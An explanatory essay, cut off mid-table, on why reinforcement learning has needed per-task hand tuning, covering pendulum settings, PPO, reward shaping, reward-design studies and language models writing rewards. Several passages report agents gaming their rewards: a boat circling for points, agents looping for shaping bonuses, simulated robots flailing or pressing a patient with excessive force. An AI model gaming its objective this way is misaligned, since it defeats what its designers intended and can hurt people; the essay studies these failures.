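# Why reinforcement learning has needed hand tuning for each task, and how that has limited its scaling

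## How reinforcement learning works and what people must choose by hand

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by attempting it many times and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what it did, without being shown the right moves. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and in recent years to improve language models at mathematics and software work. The basic method is the same for all of these, but through most of the field's history people rebuilt much of it for each new task. They wrote a new reward, searched for new training settings and often added components that served only that task. This labour is one possible explanation for why AI companies used their computing power first on a different method, pretraining on text, and only later on RL.

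### A pendulum, and the decisions that come before training

In one reinforcement learning task, a program must use a motor to swing a rod up on its pivot and hold it there. The Google researcher Alex Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, called this the simplest continuous-control task in what was then the most common test suite. People still had to make many choices by hand before a program could start learning it.

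The documentation page Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* records what the designers chose. At each step the program receives three numbers: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and its angular velocity. It responds with one number, a torque between −2 and 2. The rod starts at a random angle with a small random velocity, and the attempt stops after 200 steps. Gravity is 10 metres per second squared unless the user asks for something else. After each step the program receives

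reward = −(angle² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.001 × torque²)

with the angle in radians and zero meaning upright. The best possible reward is therefore zero, for a rod that stands still at the top with the motor off. A rod hanging motionless earns about −9.9 per step, and the worst case is about −16.3.

A designer chose the three weights in that formula by judgement. Running the motor at full power brings a penalty of 0.004 per step, the same as letting the rod lean by less than four degrees, so the formula barely penalizes energy use. Swinging past the top at maximum speed brings a penalty of 6.4, the same as a lean of about 145 degrees. A designer who wanted to save energy would have chosen different weights, and training would have produced a different controller.

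Other software teams have made different choices, none of them dictated by physics, for what is recognisably the same pendulum. In CSuite's *Pendulum*, the rod starts from the hanging position, the program picks one of three actions, the reward is either 0 or 1, and the attempt never ends. RLForge's version gives the program the angle itself rather than its sine and cosine, and sets the reward to minus the size of the angle. MotrixLab's reward adds up several hand-written terms, including a bonus for being near upright, a term that steers the rod's energy towards the amount it needs at the top, and penalties for speed.

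Someone must also choose a learning algorithm, a neural network to turn observations into torques, a way of trying actions that the program does not already favour, and hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training rather than learned during it. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing Pendulum-v1*, the page for a trained model from a popular software library, lists one tuned combination. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, is 0.001. Four copies of the simulator run side by side for 1,024 steps each before every update, and the program then makes ten passes over that batch. Training lasts 100,000 steps, or 500 attempts. The program uses a special kind of exploration noise, which it redraws every four steps. The list has several more entries, and the sample code on the same page differs from it on two of them.

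This list is short by the field's standards. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 16 hyperparameters for DQN, the 2015 algorithm that learned to play Atari games from the screen image, and 25 for its successor, Rainbow. These counts exclude all choices about the shape of the network.

### The loop, the return and the value function

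OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its teaching guide, describes RL as a loop between an agent, the learner, and an environment, the world or program it acts in. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes and returns a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a neural network whose weights are adjusted during training. One complete attempt is called an episode or rollout.

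Most policies in this account are deliberately random. For the pendulum, the network outputs an average torque, and the agent draws the actual torque from a bell curve around that average. The agent explores by trying the different torques this produces. If it always applied its current best guess, it would never find out that a harder push works better.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the attempt, usually with later rewards discounted:

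G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, commonly 0.99. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, a reward 200 steps away 13%, and a reward 460 steps away 1%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so practitioners speak of a planning horizon of roughly 100 steps, which is half of a pendulum episode. Small changes in γ can change the horizon greatly, from 10 steps at 0.9 to 10,000 at 0.9999.

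The tuned pendulum settings from Stable-Baselines3 use a discount factor of 0.9. This short horizon works because the reward changes at every step as the rod rises. In CSuite's pendulum, the rod starts at the bottom and the only rewards are 0 and 1. The same agent would count a reward fifty steps away at about half a percent of its value. Researchers call a reward sparse if it arrives only on success, and shaped if someone has added rewards for partial progress. The right discount depends on which kind the agent receives, so a person who rewrites the reward may also have to search for new settings.

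A value function is a learned estimate of the return the agent can expect from a given situation. It lets the agent judge an action before the episode is over. If the value function predicts a return of −400 from some position, and the return after a certain torque is −370, that torque did 30 better than expected. An action's advantage is the difference between how well it does and how well the policy does on average from the same situation.

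The value of a situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. An RL algorithm can therefore train its estimate of one situation's value towards a target that includes an estimate of the next situation's value. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the agent learn without waiting for the end of a long episode, but errors in one estimate carry over into the next.

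### What one update does

Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent runs its current policy for a while and records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The algorithm then estimates an advantage for every recorded action and shifts the network's weights in the direction

average of [ ∇ log π(action | observation) × advantage ]

where π(action | observation) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Multiplying by the advantage makes good surprises more likely next time and bad ones less likely. If the pendulum policy's average torque was 0.5, the agent happened to draw 1.2, and the result beat expectations, the update moves the average up from 0.5 towards 1.2. Had the result disappointed, the average would move down, away from 1.2.

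No step in this procedure identifies why an attempt went well. A badly chosen torque in the middle of a lucky episode can get credit along with the other actions, and only averaging over many episodes removes the error.

The agent also produces its own data, so a bad update yields a bad policy, which then collects bad experience for the next update. Collecting experience takes substantial resources, so people are tempted to take many steps on the same batch, which makes overshooting more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reported that repeated steps on one batch often led to destructively large changes. The paper's remedy, PPO, has become one of the most widely used RL algorithms, including for language models, according to verl's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*.

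PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. For each recorded action it computes a ratio ρ, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then maximises the average of

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and ε is a hyperparameter, typically 0.2. Take an action that had a probability of 10% and turned out well. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 12%, and beyond that the objective stays flat, so the update has no reason to go further. For an action that turned out badly, the gain stops at 8%. The minimum makes the rule lopsided in a useful way: if the probability of a good action has *fallen*, the objective counts the whole loss and the next step pulls the action back.

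The clip removes the incentive for the new policy to move far from the old one, but OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a later chapter of the teaching guide, warns that the new policy can still end up too far away. The guide's code therefore also stops an update early when the two policies differ by more than a set amount. An older algorithm, TRPO, explicitly constrained how far the policy could move. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to that constraint that needs less computation than TRPO.

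Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a policy acting at random got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. With the clip removed and nothing in its place, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, because of a very low score on one task. The clip clearly helped in this test, but 21 runs per setting is too few to say much about the differences between neighbouring values of ε.

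The paper opens with the need for a method that succeeds on many problems without hyperparameter tuning, but its appendix gives three lists of settings, one each for the seven robot tasks, a three-dimensional humanoid and Atari games. The table shows these alongside the settings for the pendulum.

| Setting | Pendulum (Stable-Baselines3) | Seven robot tasks (Schulman and colleagues) | Humanoid (Schulman and colleagues) | Atari (Schulman and colleagues) |
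|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from each simulator per batch | 1,024 | 2,048 | 512 | 128 |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 | adjusted during training | 0.00025, falling to 0 |
| Discount γ | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Settings can vary even more widely. A settings file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives a discount of 0.9999, a learning rate of 0.0000777 and batches of 8 steps for another simple control task. These differences don't prove that each task needed its own settings, but they do show that the people who trained these agents did not expect one set to work for every task.

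### Pretraining on text

Pretraining is the method against which later comparisons measure RL. It trains a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of existing text. For a text of N tokens the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −(1/N) × sum over t of log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The true next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. The formula resembles the policy gradient, since both adjust the log-probability of a choice, but in pretraining the text supplies the correct choice at every position, and every position counts equally. Pretraining requires no advantage estimates or exploration, and its data do not change when the model gets worse. People still choose hyperparameters for pretraining, but they do not write separate losses for chemistry and French.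 The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

Developers combine the two methods when they apply RL to a pretrained model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the language model is then the policy. It writes completions to prompts, and the algorithm adjusts its weights according to their scores. Some older parts of RL algorithms matter less in that setting. A chapter from the publisher Manning notes that PPO's clip often does little when developers take only one gradient step per batch. This follows from the formula, because before that step the current policy is identical to the one that generated the batch, so every probability ratio is exactly 1.

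### Three kinds of hand work

The pendulum's long list of decisions sorts into three kinds of work, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

One thing people must do by hand is specify the task. They have to write a formula or program that defines what counts as doing well, and decide what the agent observes and which actions it can take. A better learning algorithm does not remove this job, because the algorithm has no other information about what people want.

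People also choose the learning rate, batch size, discount factor, clipping threshold, network architecture and exploration noise to make learning work. Users of a pendulum controller don't care about these settings, but the algorithm fails or learns very slowly without suitable values. A robust enough algorithm would make most of this tuning unnecessary.

Finally, people build machinery for particular tasks. Game-playing programs have relied on tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one, and on self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Irpan lists self-play as an ingredient of both AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and OpenAI's early bot for the video game Dota 2. People may also design a curriculum, a planned progression from easy versions of a task to hard ones. For the pendulum, Farama's software lets the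 user narrow the range of starting positions, so a trainer could begin with the rod nearly upright and widen the range later.

Choices that define the goal overlap with choices that help the agent learn. MotrixLab's reward includes an energy term to help the agent learn the swing, although energy is not itself the goal. The discount is part of the definition of the return, but according to OpenAI's guide, practitioners frequently optimise the undiscounted sum and use the discount only when estimating values, which makes it a learning aid. More work on one choice can often reduce the work needed on another. A person can shape the reward until a crude algorithm copes, or add search until a sparse reward is enough. Any estimate of the effort that hand tuning takes has to account for this trade-off.

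Getting RL to work felt laborious in the late 2010s. In a comment that Irpan reproduced in 2018, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that learning from labelled examples "wants to work", while "RL must be forced to work". He said a mistake or a badly tuned setting would probably leave a policy worse than random, and even well-tuned training would fail about 30% of the time. Three in ten of Irpan's own pendulum runs also failed. Karpathy was describing networks trained from scratch with the tools of the time. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still called RL "terrible", but added that everything before it had been much worse. His complaint had also shifted from the difficulty of getting RL to learn at all to how little a model can learn from a single score at the end of a long attempt.

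## Designing the reward

A sparse reward, such as a single score at the end of a long attempt, has a major advantage because the agent can raise its return only by finishing the task. The designer doesn't have to guess how the task should be done, and developers still use sparse rewards to train language models on problems with checkable answers. But a single score teaches an agent little, as Karpathy complained. Early in training, an agent that never succeeds gets 0 every time and cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A shaped reward also gives credit for partial progress, so the agent can learn from its first attempts. However, it learns to collect that credit, and whether it also does the task depends on how well the designer chose what to reward.

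Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using MiniGrid, a collection of small maze-like worlds. In one world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Agents trained with PPO on the sparse reward alone succeeded in 2.3% of attempts after 3,000 episodes, while those that also received hand-written bonuses succeeded every time. In another world, where the agent only has to find its way through four rooms, hand-written bonuses lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%, even though the team had tuned the size of the bonuses.

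### A loophole in a corridor

A sensible bonus can ruin a task. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, ten steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the attempt, and there is no time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects the points on its tenth step, when they are worth 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1. An untrained agent that steps forward and back at random needs roughly 100 steps to arrive. In a corridor of 100 steps it would need about 10,000, because the time grows with the square of the distance. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step that brings the agent nearer to the goal.

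Walking straight to the goal is now worth 18.7 points, of which 9.6 come from the bonuses. But the agent can also step forward, step back, and repeat this for ever, earning a point on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The best policy under the new reward therefore never finishes. Even when the agent is one step from the goal, finishing is worth 1 + 10 = 11 points, while turning back and resuming the loop is worth almost 50.

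The designer could raise the prize at the goal to about 50, or lower the discount factor, which is a hyperparameter. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth only about 5 points, so the agent goes to the goal. The agent's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.956, even though the corridor, the prize and the bonus stay the same. Nobody can therefore tell whether this reward is correct without knowing the discount factor.

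Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem with an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle, according to their 1998 report, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Bonuses that cancel out

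Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Their designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising that situation is. For moving from s to a new situation s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a more promising situation gains by this, and one that slips back has to return what it gained.

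In the corridor, the potential can be minus the number of steps still to go, which is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. Stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.9. Over a whole attempt, the discounted extras add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. That leaves −Φ(s₀) and a last term that is zero at the goal and shrinks to zero if the attempt never ends. From the start of the corridor, the agent therefore gets exactly 10 extra points whatever it does. Finishing is worth 19.1 and looping is worth 10, the same gap of 9.1 as under the sparse reward, so the agent no longer has a reason to loop.

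Klassen's slides give the general proof. Under the shaped reward, the value of taking an action in situation s equals its value under the original reward minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action the agent could take there, subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. This holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other addition can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

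The designer still has to choose the potential, Φ. A constant Φ is safe but gives the agent almost no guidance. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the best return that an agent can achieve from each situation. With that as Φ, the agent would only need to look one step ahead, but anyone who had the function would already have solved the task. People therefore use estimates. One experiment in the slides uses a grid where a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. The researchers reasoned that each attempted step towards the goal yields about 0.8 steps of progress, so they set Φ to minus the distance divided by 0.8. When they added flags to collect in a fixed order, they needed a new formula, based on the number of flags already collected and an estimate of how many steps it would take to reach the goal directly. Under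 the theorem, a wrong estimate is harmless, but the designer still has to produce one for each task.

The theorem also preserves whatever reward the designer started from, including a mistaken one.

### A boat and a robot arm

A well-known example of a mistaken reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

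DeepMind (2020) later attributed the agent's circling to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That explanation is right if finishing the race is the real reward and the targets are an addition to it, but the researchers had never written down a reward for finishing. If they had added a potential-based shaping reward to the game's score, the agent would still have circled in the lagoon, because circling earns a high score. The game's designers had laid out the targets for human players, who already want to race.

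Robotics teams faced the opposite problem, with goals that were easy to state but very hard to reach by chance. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent controlled nine joints and had 7.5 seconds per attempt. It had to reach the brick, grasp it in a way that allowed stacking, and line the two bricks up precisely. The team built a composite reward with terms for the successive stages, and also gave the agent the distance between gripper and brick as a ready-made input. Without that input, learning took two to three times as much experience. The agent learned the whole task in under 10 million steps, and in about a million when the team also started attempts from situations that had occurred in successful ones.

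Popov and colleagues kept a sparse reward of 1 for success on two easier parts of the task, grasping a brick and stacking one already in the gripper. Their learning algorithm normally updated its networks once per simulated step, and at that rate the agents had made no visible progress on stacking after a million steps. With the same reward but 40 updates per step, the first successful stacking policies appeared after 200,000 steps. The difficulty of learning from a sparse reward therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and a team that writes elaborate bonuses may be compensating for a poorly chosen algorithm setting.

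### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

People mostly design a reward by trying one, looking at the result and changing it. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues used a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls in between. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They let each number take nine values between −1 and 1. After they removed combinations that plainly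 reward the wrong behaviour, 5,196 rewards remained.

They trained ten agents on each of these rewards over 2,000 episodes with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every situation. They ranked the rewards by how well fed the agents had been, changed one setting, and ranked them again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by human experts. The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

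| What changed | Rewards compared | Agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the four other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8. Booth and colleagues say that such a reward is overfit to the settings used to choose it.

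One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents with this reward were well fed for an average of about 94,000 of 400,000 steps when the discount was 0.8, and about 12,600 when it was 0.99. As in the corridor, changing the discount can change which behaviour is best. That can't fully explain the changes in the ranking, because changing the learning rate altered the ranking almost as much, and the learning rate has no effect on which policy is optimal.

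Some of the disorder is probably noise. Each score is an average over only ten runs, and rankings built on such averages would shift somewhat even if only the random seed changed. In the most striking comparison between algorithms, agents trained under one expert's reward first averaged 232,055 well-fed steps with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but much smaller than the one that had drawn attention to this reward. The repeat runs do establish that real reversals happen, but how common they are is less certain than it appears from the table.

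Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people from four American research universities design rewards. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research on RL, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty. They were paid $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

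To check the submitted rewards, the researchers computed the best policy under each and compared it with the best policy for the true measure, so that failures of learning could not affect the result. 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that did not describe the task, even though they had only four numbers to choose.

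Their remarks during the session show how this happened. One participant decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should earn 1, that being both was worst and should earn −1, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Being only hungry therefore earned 0.3, and being only thirsty −0.35. The ranking seems reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, and its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 points a step. The food can be nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty again, after which it loses a point on each step back to the water. Of the participants, 83% talked about rewards as scores for how good each condition is, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

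97% of participants added rewards for partial progress, although every available algorithm could have learned from the sparse reward. They tried four different rewards on average. Booth and colleagues report that 68% of experts ended up with an overfit reward, but that is 15 of 22, counting only experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. The criterion for overfitting was also broad. A reward counted as overfit if any of the participant's earlier attempts did clearly better with any of three standard algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the participant had picked. People with more than an hour, or more experience than a course provides, may well make fewer mistakes. But a real robot's reward has many more than four numbers, and there is no computed optimum to check it against.

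One recommendation is to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps a particular algorithm learn. This would at least let researchers compare algorithms fairly, but someone may have to rewrite the second definition when the algorithm changes.

### Language models as reward designers

Trial and error is slow and people are not very good at it, so researchers have tried having language models do it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that most later ones resemble. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards as Python programs. The system trains a policy with PPO under each candidate and scores the policies with a separate fitness function, which measures the real goal, such as whether two robot hands have passed an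 object between them. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. Each search takes five rounds, and *Eureka* ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 training runs.

The record of individual terms matters because an overall score doesn't show what to change. Average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% when the researchers withheld the record. With it, Eureka's rewards beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The rewards also got a simulated hand to spin a pen continuously when combined with a curriculum in which the hand first learned to turn the pen to given positions. Without the curriculum, the hand didn't complete a single cycle.

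The comparison with human designers was slightly unfair to both sides. People had tuned the PPO settings to suit the human rewards, which, if Booth and colleagues are right, put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could test hundreds of candidate rewards against the same measure used in the final comparison. GPT-4's first rewards were worse than the human ones on average, and overtook them only after revision. Eureka's success therefore seems to come mostly from repeated search, with a language model good enough to make each new guess worth testing.

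*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) introduced BIRD, software that expresses 14 published methods as settings of a single loop, so that researchers can compare them with the same language model, learning algorithm and amount of training. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight candidate rewards. All eight were valid programs, but the policies trained under them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, so even a model much newer than GPT-4 could not reliably write a good reward without testing it.

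The team compared six methods and found few consistent differences between them. They then switched 30 individual design choices on and off, over nine tasks with five runs each. These included ideas from earlier papers, such as maintaining a large population of candidates, and several of their own. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that earned the most under its own reward, in place of the last version
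- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- judging candidates by success at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation

With 30 comparisons, one of these could be due to chance. Most of the additions made no reliable difference when tested outside the paper that introduced them. Reward designers' intuitions had already proved unreliable in Hungry Thirsty, and intuitions about how to automate reward design seem no better.

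Further rounds also brought diminishing returns. The rewards are mostly weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights. The revised rewards did not move closer to the benchmarks' own rewards, and closeness to those had almost no relation to how well the policies performed. Several quite different formulas can evidently train the same behaviour, which is part of why search works.

### How generated rewards fail

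To examine the bad rewards in more detail, Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, a smaller model, to write one reward for each task without testing it, and then sorted the failures.

The most damaging type is called reward flooding, where small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In the world with the key and the door, one reward function written by a language model gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting it and finished about 5% of its attempts. The bicycle reward of 1998 had the same flaw. Other reward functions misused the simulator, for example by giving an action the wrong number or looking up information that the simulator doesn't provide. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

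The agents' success depended mostly on which reward the model happened to write. The team trained agents in the key-and-door world under five generated rewards, using the same five random seeds for each, and attributed 96% of the variation in success to the reward. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five rewards, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 66%.

They addressed this with a short trial run followed by automatic checks. If the agent earned a lot of shaped reward but succeeded in less than 20% of attempts, the system flagged possible flooding and prompted the language model to rewrite the reward, up to three times. Success in the key-and-door world rose from 58.3% with a single untested reward to 97.6% with this process. In KeyCorridor, a harder world, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for the team's own hand-written reward.

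The instructions for rewriting included a human-written list of common failures. When the researchers removed the list and the warnings and gave the model only its scores, success fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. With the list restored but without specific warnings, it recovered to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the improvement thus came from human experience of how rewards go wrong. People write such a list only once, which takes less work than designing a new reward for every task. Better models may also need it less. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the list and a complete description of the simulator, its first rewards achieved 91.1% and 84.2%, none of them misused the simulator, and the benefit of rewriting was no longer statistically clear.

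The checks also rely on assumptions about the task. Simulated running and hopping have no point at which the agent succeeds, so the success rate was always zero and the flooding alarm went off every time. In response, the model removed useful terms from its rewards. On the hopping task, agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 882, while those trained with redesigned rewards scored 525 for the same total training time.

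### What people still have to do

For simulated robots, automation has taken over much of the most tedious work, which is writing the reward's terms, guessing their weights, waiting for a training run and guessing again. People still have to supply the simulator, a description of the task and a learning algorithm with workable settings. In Eureka and most of its successors, they also have to supply a measure of success for the search to optimize, and any defect in that measure carries over into the result.

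Bhamidipaty and colleagues found such a defect in HumanoidBench, a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated how natural the behaviour looked. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reward available under the benchmark's hand-written formula, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their way forward. The raters were few and not independent, but the team also wrote two simple programs, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these earned about as much. The fault was in the benchmark's reward, and a more powerful search made it more apparent.

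Unnatural movement is harmless in a simulator but could hurt a real person. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, a policy with a good score at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Whoever wrote the description presumably saw no need to rule this out. The problem was less extreme across all the tasks. Of 75 videos in which the raters thought the robot had done its task, 11 showed it moving in a markedly unnatural way.

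A model that understands images can watch the policy and judge it, which avoids the need to write a measure of success. Bhamidipaty and colleagues assembled such a method from simple parts, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge and no access to the benchmark scores. It outranked all but one of the six published methods, five of which could use information from the benchmark. But the judge was least accurate on the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly twice the human error. Images don't show how hard a robot is pressing, and some of the camera views hid the part of the scene that mattered until a person noticed and changed them. In earlier work by Ma and colleagues, a person filled this role by describing what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward. Most of 20 outside viewers preferred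 the resulting gait, although it was slightly slower.

Some of the hand tuning has also shifted from individual tasks to the method used across them. BIRD has more than 300 configurable choices, and its developers developed their own method by trying 24 configurations on four tasks, using judgement to pick the starting point for each new batch. This saves work because people tune once for many tasks, and the resulting method held up on tasks not used to develop it.

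The computation, by contrast, must be repeated for every task. A standard search in BIRD trains 40 policies to produce one reward. On HumanoidBench, each search took about 24 hours on a high-end H200 graphics processor, which is manageable. A team whose single training run occupies a data centre for weeks could not repeat it 40 times to find out which bonuses work. It could search on a smaller model with an algorithm that needs less computation and then reuse the reward in the full run, but the Hungry Thirsty experiments give little reason to expect that the same reward would still be the best one.

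## Why small changes can decide whether training works

Two training runs with the same reward, algorithm and settings can end very differently. Irpan found this when he implemented a published algorithm and tried it on the pendulum. After fixing the bugs in his code, he ran the program ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. The program learned to control the pendulum in seven runs and failed in three, a result he counted as working.

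Such failures also make bugs hard to find. When an RL program does no better than chance, the cause may be a bug, a bad setting or an unlucky seed, whereas Irpan would be confident that a supervised program (one that learns from labelled examples) with the same result had a bug. Correct code that fails three times in ten will fail twice in a row 9% of the time, so a programmer has to repeat each test several times before blaming the code. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, which in Irpan's case could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 65%.

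Several mechanisms make training this fragile, and they tend to make each other worse.

### Agents make their own training data

A supervised program learns from a fixed dataset. If it mistakes a cat for a dog early in training, it still sees the same pictures afterwards, with the same correct labels. For an RL agent, the quality of the data depends on what the agent learned earlier, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper traces the differences between runs to the random weights that networks usually start with, and to each agent's own stream of experience, which varies because chance affects both the agent's actions and the environment's responses.

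Patterson and colleagues ran 30 agents with the same algorithm and settings in a simple maze, and the best and worst learned at very different rates. In one run they examined more closely, the agent reached the goal by chance in under 200 steps. Its next attempt took so long that the discounted return was almost zero. It eventually learned to reach the goal in 15 to 17 steps.

Other agents never recover from a bad start. Irpan describes one that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, and ended up travelling on its back. His best guess is that the agent, moving randomly, first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, so it learned to fall forward every time. It then found that a strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. From there, wriggling forward upside down was easier to learn than getting up and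 running. Each change raised the return, but the agent never got the experience of running that it needed to learn a better way to move.

In another failed run, the random initial weights made a robot arm apply nearly its maximum force at every joint. The arm spun from the start, and the agent would have needed several unusual actions in a row to stop it. PPO's clip discourages large changes in a single update, but it can't prevent many small changes in the same direction from adding up.

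### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a task requires ten choices in a row, each with two options, and gives a reward of 1 only if all ten are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. With twenty choices, it succeeds once in 1,048,576. The table shows the chance that a batch of random attempts contains at least one success.

| Attempts in the batch | Ten choices | Twenty choices |
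|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6% | 0.006% |
| 256 | 22% | 0.02% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.4% |

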